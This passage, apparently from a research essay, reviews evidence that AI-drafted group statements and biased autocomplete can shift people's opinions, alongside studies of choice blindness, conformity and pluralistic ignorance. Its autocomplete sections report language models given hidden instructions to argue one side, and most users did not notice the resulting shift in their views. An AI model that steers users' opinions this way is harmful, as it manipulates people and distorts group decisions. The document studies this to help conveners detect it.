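A panel that starts from a draft may produce a different statement from one that starts with a blank page, even if the draft changes nobody's mind. Editing takes effort, so members may leave in wording they would not have chosen. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited fewer than a quarter of the AI paragraphs. A draft also directs attention to the points it mentions, so members may not think of others. The draft may also change members' opinions, which is the hardest of these effects to detect at sign-off.

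| Effect | Example from the congestion-charge panel | Can she see it by consulting her present opinion? | Can she see it by consulting what she wrote beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | She still wants the buses to come first, but leaves "together with" in the text | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | The draft discusses air quality, and she forgets about night-shift workers | Probably not | Yes, if she had written about them |
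| Opinion | She comes to think that the buses can improve after the charge begins | No | Yes |

A convener who sees only the approved text can't tell whether people's opinions have changed. To find out, researchers have to ask people about the issue separately from the text.

### Biased suggestions and later opinions

The most direct evidence comes from experiments with autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

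In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The effect on the texts was larger, at about half a standard deviation. Some of this larger effect came from people in a hurry, but even those who spent four to six minutes wrote texts that leaned towards the assistant's side.

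*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments involving 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and favouring standardized tests, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote unaided. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

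People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so reading an argument doesn't seem to fully explain the shift, although people may have paid more attention to suggestions that kept appearing as they wrote.

About 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably favoured testing less from the start, which would have made a shift towards supporting it harder to find.

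The second experiment recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could measure how each person's views changed. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Attitudes moved towards GPT-4's position, except in the control group.

### Awareness and warnings

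Most people exposed to the biased suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues found that 30% of participants noticed the assistant was unbalanced when it argued against their view, compared with only 10% when it argued for their view. A draft that leans towards the nine conditional supporters of the congestion charge may likewise seem slanted mainly to the three opponents.

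Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that warning people about the bias would reduce the shift in their opinions. In their second experiment, they warned some participants before writing and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues' pop-up notices were also ineffective, although they were meant to change what people approved rather than what they believed.

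Research on numerical anchoring is less discouraging. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, interventions against bias, taken together, were associated with smaller anchoring effects. Two attempts to replicate experiments related to Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) found no sign that warning people beforehand reduces anchoring, so other methods may work better than a warning. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the autocomplete study's lead author, told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

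The effect is probably smaller at sign-off than in these experiments, because the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided and participants wrote with them instead of reading a finished text. Panel members are more like the group that read a list of arguments, where the effect was weaker. Participants took the surveys soon after writing, so nobody knows whether the shift would have lasted. But a panel signs its statement within minutes of reading it, so even a brief shift could affect approval.

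### How writers take up a suggested idea

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and played back a recording of each session to help them recall their thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

Writers usually search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. With autocomplete, a suggestion appeared when participants paused, often before they had finished thinking. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." The writer was now deciding whether she agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what she thought about social media.

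That test was often easy to pass. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another called the suggestions "more like a default". People then made the accepted text their own by rewording it and adding examples from their lives, usually without changing its main idea.

Some of these edits were careful. One participant removed "overall" from the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A panel would have to notice small changes in meaning like this one, and people who work on a text can do so. However, the edited sentence was still based on the assistant's claim, and the participant went on to explain why it was true.

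Judging by the logs, the assistant also seems to have influenced what people wrote in their own words. The odds that an essay would mention a topic were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen a suggestion about it. When Bhat and colleagues counted only text that the writer had typed, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers would have mentioned a topic anyway, about 50% would mention it after seeing a suggestion by the first measure, and about 29% by the second.

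The ratios somewhat overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues what a writer has already begun. Someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. But people were assigned to the two assistants at random, so this can't explain the differences between the groups. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

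Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but they could only judge the ideas they saw. A panel member reviewing a finished draft has the same kind of control. She may be able to strike out a sentence about air quality, but she may not notice that the draft leaves out night-shift workers.

### Comparing the draft with an earlier record

Suppose a panel member would rate her support for an unconditional charge at 40 out of 100, and the draft conveys support of 70. The gap is 30 points. If reading the draft moves her opinion a fraction *k* of the way towards it, the gap left for her to notice is

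remaining gap = (1 − *k*) × original gap

If *k* is one third, her support rises to 50 and the gap shrinks to 20 points. If *k* is 1, the gap disappears, and she could check every word without finding anything to object to. Reading more slowly would not help, because the opinion she is checking against has moved. If she wrote down her rating of 40 before seeing the draft, she can compare the draft with that and still find the full 30-point gap. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any shift towards the draft.

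In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of trials where it matched. Without a record of their first answers, the changed answers would have looked like independent agreement with the AI.

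Asking people afterwards what they used to think is a poor substitute for asking them beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of their experiment what they had thought before it, and found that the assistant had shifted even these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. People's reports of whether they have changed their minds are also doubtful, since most of those who used the biased assistants denied being influenced. So some of the Habermas Machine's participants who reported no change of view may have been mistaken.

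A convener using the Habermas Machine already has a suitable record, the participants' written opinions, and could show each person their own next to the draft. A panel that meets in person needs to time the record more carefully. If members write their opinions before the discussion, a later change could come from the draft or from learning from one another, which is the purpose of meeting. Writing their opinions after the discussion but before seeing the draft isolates the draft's effect better.

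The record also has to contain the details that matter. A rating of 40 doesn't show what a member thinks about buses, so the convener should ask members to write down their conditions and reasons in a sentence or two.

Even a good record can mislead, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who gives an extreme rating will tend to give a milder one later, with or without a draft, so a moderate draft could seem to have changed opinions that would have become milder anyway. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used a control group to rule this out, but a panel of 12 has none. If a member's present view differs from the record, that is a reason to ask her about it, but it doesn't prove that the draft caused the change.

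Writing an opinion down may also make people cling to it. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions beforehand for this reason. A little stubbornness could help if it offsets the draft's influence, but it could also stop a member from accepting a sensible compromise.

### Persuasion by good points

The people in these experiments may have reasonably changed their minds because the suggestions contained sound arguments they had not considered. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed described it this way. One said that a suggestion made "complete sense", and another that the assistant had "kinda convinced" them that the disadvantages were greater.

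The failure of the warnings fits this reading well, because a good argument for standardized testing remains good after the reader learns that the assistant only offers arguments on one side. The shift among people who accepted no text also fits this reading, since they had still seen the arguments.

An earlier version of the 2026 paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully account for their influence. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt that information is the full explanation, because people's texts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas arguments should have convinced them gradually. This is weak evidence about people's opinions, because a writer can accept a slanted opening sentence before she believes it.

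Williams-Ceci offered Dolan several other explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, as self-perception theory predicts. Writing one-sided text may also make that side's points easier to recall. Harris and colleagues did not find similar selective recall with numbers, but it could still occur with arguments.

To separate persuasion from these other effects, researchers could ask people beforehand which arguments they already know. If the shift comes from learning, it should be small among people who had already considered all the arguments and largest among those who see unfamiliar ones. Researchers could also have an assistant suggest the same conclusions with weak reasons or none. People who respond to good points should then shift much less, while people who infer their opinions from their own text should shift about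 as much as before.

In the comparison with static text, the two groups may not have taken in the same arguments, because people can skim a list but can't easily ignore suggestions that appear at the cursor. A memory test would show whether attitudes still differ between the two groups among people who remember the same number of arguments. Asking participants why they changed their minds would be less useful, because they might unknowingly invent reasons.

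A shift caused by persuasion would be more legitimate, but a convener would still need to know about it. If three panel members drop their condition about buses because the draft makes a good case for acting quickly, they are entitled to change their minds. But the council will assume the panel reached this view through discussion, when it came from a drafting system that nobody had the chance to answer. A convener who has a record of the members' earlier views can tell the rest of the panel about the change and let them respond before anyone signs.

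## Whether opinions change after people defend a position they did not choose

A panel member who approves a faulty statement may later have to defend it to a neighbour, a reporter or a convener. Defending it may change her opinion, just as reading the draft can. The Lund researchers used altered survey answers to test for such changes.

### Altered answers, minutes and a week later

In the earlier political experiments, the researchers revealed the trick straight away, so they could not tell whether its effects lasted. Strandberg and colleagues waited a week to reveal it in their two 2018 experiments, which also linked confidence and analytic skill to correction. In the first, 140 people at Lund University rated 12 policy proposals on a tablet, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One proposal would have put the state back in charge of Swedish schools, which municipalities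 run.

The tablet then showed each participant four of their answers. It had moved two of them, picked at random, across the midpoint to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Everyone read the four proposals aloud and said what each rating meant. Half also had to explain their reasons. Participants could use a button to change any rating they thought was wrong.

A few minutes later, participants rated the same proposals again on paper, mixed with new ones. They did so again about a week later, and only then learned about the alterations. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people. Participants accepted 51.6% of the alterations in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second.

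The table gives the share of answers that ended up on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer. The row for all altered answers combines the two rows above it.

| Answers | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
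| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All altered | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

### Why accepted and corrected answers are hard to compare

The top row may not mean that accepting an altered answer changed most people's minds, even for a few minutes, because the researchers randomized only which answers to alter. Participants determined which alterations counted as accepted, and they tended to accept changes to weak answers. A slightly careless mark can move an answer of 55 across the midpoint, but not an answer of 95. Some people may also have misread a proposal the first time, accepted the altered answer because it suited them better, and given their real opinion later.

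*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) discusses a similar problem that Chen and Risen found in research on ordinary choices. Chen and Risen had people rate paintings twice before choosing between two of them. The second ratings had already shifted in favour of the painting people later chose. The choice could not have caused this shift, so it must have revealed a preference that the first rating had measured badly. Accepting an altered answer may likewise reveal that the original answer was a poor measure of someone's opinion.

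Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids the problem. In the first experiment, minutes after the alterations, altered answers had moved 12.8 mm further towards the other side than unaltered ones on a 100 mm scale. A week later, the difference was 4.6 mm. In the second experiment, the difference fell from 12.1 mm to 7.3 mm over the same period.

These averages include the corrected answers, which hardly moved. If altering an answer has no effect when the person corrects it, the accepted answers must account for the whole difference:

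average shift in accepted answers = 12.8 ÷ 0.516 ≈ 25 mm

The same calculation gives 9 mm after a week, and 24 mm and 15 mm for the second experiment. Directly comparing accepted with corrected answers gives 22 mm and 13 mm in the first experiment, and 21 mm and 14 mm in the second. The two methods agree fairly well, so the way people sorted their own answers probably didn't distort the results much.

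### The effect of giving reasons

Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had explained the answer shifted further than those who had only acknowledged it. A few minutes later, the difference was 9.6 mm in the first experiment and 10.5 mm in the second. Combining the experiments, Strandberg and colleagues estimated that after a week, accepted answers were still about 20 mm from the original if people had given reasons and about 10 mm if they had not.

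This comparison is also not fully randomised, even though the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, because people who had to give reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the alterations (53.3% against 43.6%, and 55.6% against 45.7%). Having to justify an answer may have led some of them to notice that they didn't believe it. The people who still accepted the altered answer would then be those it suited best, and they might have shifted further even without giving reasons.

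Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only 3.0 mm and 3.4 mm to the shift, and neither result was statistically significant. The experiments are good evidence that accepting an altered answer shifts opinions, but weaker evidence that giving reasons for it adds to the shift.

The second experiment also timed how long people spoke. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who spoke longer did not shift their opinions more, but among people who eventually corrected it, those who took longer shifted further towards the altered answer. Based on informal observation, the researchers think these people often began arguing for the altered position and then changed course. People already torn between the two sides would also take longer to decide, so the arguing may not have caused the shift.

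### Later choices between faces

Johansson and colleagues found that swapping people's choices between faces had a large effect on their later choices. They showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs, asked which face in each pair was more attractive, and used the card trick to swap three of the choices. Participants explained their supposed choice and rated both faces. When they saw the pairs again, they chose the same face in 93.3% of the unaltered cases but only 56.6% of the swapped ones. The second figure includes swaps that people had noticed, so it does not depend on which swaps they noticed.

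After a swap, participants had spent extra time looking at the rejected face, and people often come to like things more as they see more of them. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers gave 20 other people a rejected face to hold for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. These people chose the same face as before 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% in a comparable group who believed they had chosen the face in their hand. Extra viewing time is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

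Another weakness, which Taya and colleagues pointed out, is that participants in the first of these experiments always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Someone in a hurry might give the first face a higher score and stick to it later. But the group that did not rate the faces at all was still less consistent after a swap (61.6%) than after an ordinary choice (83.3%).

In their own experiment in Singapore, Taya and colleagues had people rate every face separately, about six minutes after they made their choices. They measured, in standard deviations of each person's ratings, how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected.

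| What happened after the choice | Preference for the original choice, same day | Preference for the original choice, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The person explained her real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| She explained nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| She explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A swap weakened people's preference for their original choice without reversing it on average. The effect had disappeared by the follow-up, but with only 25 people taking part, the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect. Strandberg and colleagues say the follow-up took place a week later, but it came 9 to 29 days after the choices, 16 on average. The shift in political opinions might also have disappeared by then.

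Studies of ordinary choices, without any trick, conflict on whether choosing changes preferences. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* found that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later. *Does choice change preferences?*, which used lotteries for real money, found that merely choosing had no effect.

### Three explanations

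The Lund researchers favour self-perception, the idea that people partly infer their opinions from what they have said and done. According to an older theory, cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their opinions, and may change an opinion to relieve the discomfort. People may also persuade themselves with the arguments they produce. All three explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

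| Explanation | What should produce a shift | What should make it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Believing that the recorded answer is one's own | A weak memory of the original opinion |
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort at a conflict between one's opinion and one's answer | A sense of having answered freely |
| One's own arguments | Thinking of reasons for the position, even if someone else assigned it | More reasons, or more convincing ones |

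Self-perception best explains why people's opinions shifted even when they had only acknowledged an altered answer. It also fits an experiment about facts, where people are less able to argue themselves into a new view. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and then altered some of their answers about it, such as whether one of the men wore glasses. Most of the people who accepted an alteration later changed their account of the film to match it. Few changed their account when nobody had altered the answer.

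Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combine what they remember of their original opinion with the answer they saw on the screen:

new rating = *w* × altered answer + (1 − *w*) × original answer

If people give the original and altered answers equal weight, *w* is one half. In the first experiment, the original answers were on average 23 points from the midpoint, and the altered answers were on average 25 points from it on the other side. With equal weights, someone who had rated a proposal 73 and then saw 25 would now rate it 49, a shift of 24 points. Accepted answers did shift by about 24 points within minutes. After a week they were about 13 points from the original, which implies that *w* had fallen to roughly a quarter. These weights are approximate because accepted answers tended to be weaker than average to begin with. People could also compromise in this way for other reasons,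 such as wanting to stay consistent with what they had just told the experimenter.

Self-perception less easily explains why a preference persists after people learn that the evidence for it was worthless. In an experiment reported in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, participants learned that their supposed choices between faces had been random, but they still rated the "chosen" faces higher than they had before.

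The evidence for dissonance is mixed. Strandberg reports that participants in hundreds of interviews did not describe the kind of discomfort the theory requires, although people might resolve a brief conflict without remembering it. Johansson and colleagues argued against dissonance mainly because pupils did not widen when people missed a swap in the Lund group's early eye-tracking data. That argument is weaker now that *Restoring sight in choice blindness* has found wider pupils after unreported swaps.

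In the standard test of dissonance, researchers ask students to write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more than those who feel they have little choice (Sleegers, 2024, *When replication fails*). A large replication found no such difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Writing the essay did shift students' opinions, as one would expect if people persuade themselves with their own arguments.

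Janis and King found something similar in 1954. They asked people to argue aloud for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Although these people knew the prediction wasn't their own, they moved closer to it than people who had not argued for it. But this explanation can't account for the shift among people who gave no reasons in the 2018 experiments. It also predicts that people who give longer arguments will usually shift more, unless length is a poor measure of how convincing the arguments are.

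To separate the explanations, researchers could ask two groups to argue for the same position, telling only one group that it was their own recorded answer. If both groups shifted equally, the arguments would be responsible. If only the people who believed the answer was theirs shifted, self-perception would be the better explanation.

### When a convener asks for reasons

Asking panel members to explain why they approve a text would probably help some of them notice a fault, but those who still missed it might come to agree with the faulty text more strongly. For example, a member might accept "together with better bus services" and explain that income from the charge could pay for new buses. Her argument is reasonable, but it supports the altered statement, and she might never have thought of it if she had only clicked "approve".

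If members say in a later survey that the charge and the buses can arrive together, the convener may take this as independent evidence that the draft was accurate, even though the draft helped to produce the agreement. Only a record of members' opinions made before they saw the draft would reveal that those opinions had changed.

The experiments also suggest that this danger is limited. After a week, only about 27% of all altered answers were on the opposite side from the original, so a survey of everyone would still have contradicted a fully reversed statement. A convener who surveyed only the people who had accepted the alteration would get a more misleading result, because 41% to 47% of their altered answers were on the opposite side.

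If a statement is changed only slightly, a small shift in opinion might be enough for the change to go unnoticed. A member who rates an unconditional charge at 40 out of 100 would cross the midpoint if her rating rose by 12 points, but not if it rose by only 5 to 7 points, the shift that remained after a week. However, these shifts followed full reversals, and a dropped condition might move her less. The closest evidence on smaller changes comes from *Depolarizing American voters*, which concludes only that people saw themselves as more open to both candidates "at least momentarily".

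None of these experiments tested a group statement. A panel member knows she did not write the group's statement, but she still approves it herself and gives her own explanation. Wu did not report whether annotators' preferences changed after a swap.

The political experiments also followed people for only a week after a single conversation about the altered answers, but a published group statement may stay in use for months. During that time, hearing a council officer or a newspaper repeat the statement as their view might strengthen the shift in members' opinions, while talking to friends who remind them what they used to think might weaken it.

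## What happens when groups approve a statement in public

Most of the experiments so far tested people one at a time, but a panel may approve its statement together in a meeting, where the convener reads out the draft and asks whether anyone objects. One member's objection can alert 11 others to a change they missed. But a member who has noticed the change may also stay silent because nobody else is objecting. People sometimes keep quiet about a mismatch even when only an experimenter is present, and a group gives them more reasons to do so.

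### One student against a group

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), 123 college students each said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others in the room, usually six to eight students, were secretly working with the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer, and the participant heard nearly all of them before his turn came. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but under pressure from the group, participants answered wrongly 36.8% of the time.

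About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 5% always did. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had decided the group must be right. Others suspected an optical illusion but repeated the group's answer anyway, and some feared that disagreeing would reveal a defect in themselves. All of them underestimated how often they had conformed, so a convener can't rely on members to report how much pressure they felt.

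Participants made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger groups had about the same effect as three. If a panel approves a text by members speaking in turn, the fourth speaker may be under nearly as much pressure as the twelfth.

Participants with one ally who answered correctly made only a quarter as many errors as those without an ally. If the ally joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had one. Errors rose less if the ally left the room instead.

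Dissent helped even when the dissenter was wrong. When one person disagreed with the group by choosing a line even further from the correct length, participants' errors fell to 9%. A panel member who raises a mistaken objection may likewise make it easier for someone else to mention the buses, so conveners have a reason to tolerate some mistaken objections.

### From lines to political opinions

In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern. They seated each student with five people working for the researchers, and analysed the answers of 202 students. Participants answered wrongly 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25%. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*,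 people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. A panel member's colleagues also belong to the member's own group.

Rewarding accuracy may not reduce conformity on harder judgements. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which Baron and colleagues offered some of their 90 participants a chance to win $20. The offer halved conformity on easy eyewitness tasks but raised it on difficult ones. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since someone who wants badly to be right but is unsure has good reason to consult the group. Subtle framing is difficult to judge, so the most conscientious panel members may be among those who defer to the group.

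The Bern students also answered five political questions after hearing the others unanimously say yes or unanimously say no.

| Should they have more power or freedom? | Said yes after the group said yes | Said yes after the group said no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% | 23 points |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% | 43 points |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% | 38 points |
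| Citizens | 81% | 33% | 48 points |
| Companies | 46% | 8% | 38 points |

The average difference was 38 points. To see what this means, suppose that a share *c* of students repeat whatever the group says, and that a share *p* of the rest sincerely say yes. Then

share saying yes after the group says yes = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

share saying yes after the group says no = (1 − *c*)*p*

The difference is *c*, so 38% of the students followed the group, slightly more than with the lines. On trade unions, *c* is 43% and *p* is 0.29 ÷ 0.57, or about 51%, so a group in which 72% publicly supported the unions would really be about evenly split. The model is rough, because *c* varied from question to question and no students answered alone for comparison.

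The participants were strangers to one another, and Franzen and Mader note that the participants might rarely have thought about these questions. A panel that has just debated its subject may conform less.

### Going along in public and being persuaded

A student who supports the unions after hearing five others do so may have changed his mind, or he may only be repeating what they said. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard called the first informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, and the second normative influence, in which people try to meet others' expectations. A member whom the group has persuaded would also approve a draft in a secret ballot, but one who approved it only to fit in might reject it.

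*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports a version of the line experiment in which 14 participants heard the group answer aloud but wrote down their own answers. They answered wrongly 12.5% of the time, about a third of the rate in the main experiment, where participants answered aloud. All but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so even the written answers were not fully private. The lower error rate suggests that much of the conformity in the main experiment probably came from reluctance to disagree aloud.

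Deutsch and Gerard found a smaller effect of answering in public. Some of their participants sat with three people working for the researchers. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while lights showed what the other three had supposedly chosen. Over 24 trials in which the other three gave wrong answers, participants made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. Some of those behind partitions hadn't understood that their answers were anonymous, which may have reduced the difference. They could also still see everyone else's supposed answers. A secret ballot held after an open discussion has the same weakness, because members already know one another's opinions when they vote.

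Another set of participants behind partitions learned that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Copying a wrong answer could only hurt their group's chances, yet they made an average of 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as participants who were not competing as a group. Seven of the 15 said they had felt an obligation to the others. Members of a panel also share a task, and those who feel loyal to the panel may be reluctant to object when the others seem to agree.

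In a real discussion, people hear arguments as well as face pressure to conform. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people about a local political issue. After a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting it. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this was persuasion. However, Mallinson and Hatemi cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people changed their political attitudes after meeting a unanimously opposed group, even without a discussion, and the changes persisted. So some people who seem to be just going along with a group may have really changed their minds, or may do so later.

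### How a doubtful panel approves a text unanimously

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately disagree with a position but believe that most others accept it. In a 1993 study, Prentice and Miller found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were themselves. According to an essay from Princeton University, such mistakes arise among new students because each knows that he is pretending to fit in so as not to stand out, but takes the same behaviour in others as proof that they really fit in.

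Suppose the draft now reads "Most of us support a congestion charge", without the condition about buses. The panel could approve it as follows:

1. Seven of the 12 members notice that the condition has gone.
2. Each of the seven wonders whether she has missed something, and looks round before speaking.
3. She sees 11 people sitting quietly. She knows that she is quiet because she is unsure, but she takes the others' silence for agreement.
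4. She concludes that the panel must have decided to drop the condition, or that nobody else minds.
5. The convener hears no objections and records unanimous approval.

Silence can mislead even a member who was fairly confident. Say she thought there was a 70% chance that the draft was wrong. She assumes that each of the others would have a 30% chance of objecting to a wrong draft, and that nobody would object to a correct one. After 11 people have stayed silent, the odds that the draft is wrong are

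(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.046

This is a probability of about 4%. Her reasoning would be sound if the others had decided independently, but they are waiting for one another, so 11 silences give her little more evidence than one would. The figures are invented, but they show how a member can go from doubting the text to believing it without hearing any argument.

Some members may defend a text they doubt. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people enforce norms they privately oppose to show that they complied out of conviction. In their experiments, people who had gone along with a group's judgement of a wine or an academic text then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, summarise the argument that people who criticise norm-breakers will seem more sincere than bystanders,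 although the critics are more likely to have broken the norm in private. If one of the seven doubtful members tells a late objector that the panel has already settled the matter, the other doubters may think that member truly supports the text.

Surveys find pluralistic ignorance on a much larger scale. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others shared pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the real figures may have made them slightly more willing to express such views, but the range of plausible effects included zero.

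Those people were guessing about strangers. *The Illusion of Disapproval* argues that such mistakes are most likely when attitudes are private and the other group is distant. After an evening's discussion, panel members should know roughly where the others stand on the charge, but they don't know who has noticed the missing condition, because nobody has discussed the draft yet.

### An AI ally for a junior member

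Members may also keep quiet because others have power over them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI system could help such members. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount. Groups had 20 minutes for each decision, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

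Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI regularly posted arguments against the majority's view. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that some of the AI's messages came from a person. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

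| Junior's rating | No AI | AI argues against the majority | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalised when they had it. The interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. A junior who had expected the AI to win her opinion more recognition felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't. Hiding who had objected meant the group couldn't tell that any person had, whereas Asch's participants could see that their ally was a person.

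*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a short paper on the same experiment, reports that final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across all conditions. It concludes that neither kind of support was enough to change the outcomes. Three people will usually outvote one even if she speaks freely, so the 80% figure doesn't prove that anyone silenced the juniors. With 12 groups using each version of the AI, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on decisions.

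The Habermas Machine, by contrast, uses private critiques to revise the text, so an objection can have an effect without the others having to take an anonymous message seriously.

### AI agents as members of the group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied the effect of including AI agents as ordinary group members. Each group had 24 members, of whom between zero and three-quarters were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired with changing partners. Both members of a pair independently described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions, with 1 meaning identical texts.

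| Share of AI agents | Consensus in the final round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

With a few agents, consensus was slightly stronger, and the group settled on everyday comparisons, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". Larger numbers of agents disrupted the consensus. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, it reached consensus again, but on the agents' kind of description, a list of triangles and squares.

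Wording converged about as strongly in the group dominated by agents as in the group with few agents, but people in the agent-dominated group agreed less with their group's final description. Assuming everyone answered the questionnaire, the published test statistic implies that a random person from the group with few agents would report higher agreement than one from the other group about 87% of the time. Similar wording was therefore a poor sign of approval. The similarity score may have contributed to this, since people could raise it by copying a partner's phrase without liking the phrase.

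These results come from very few participants, with three agents in the 12.5% condition and six people in the 75% condition. Describing a shape also involves no loyalties or interests. But a panel that reads several AI drafts could adopt the system's phrases in a similar way, and an observer might then mistake the shared vocabulary for a shared view.

### When a group catches more than its members

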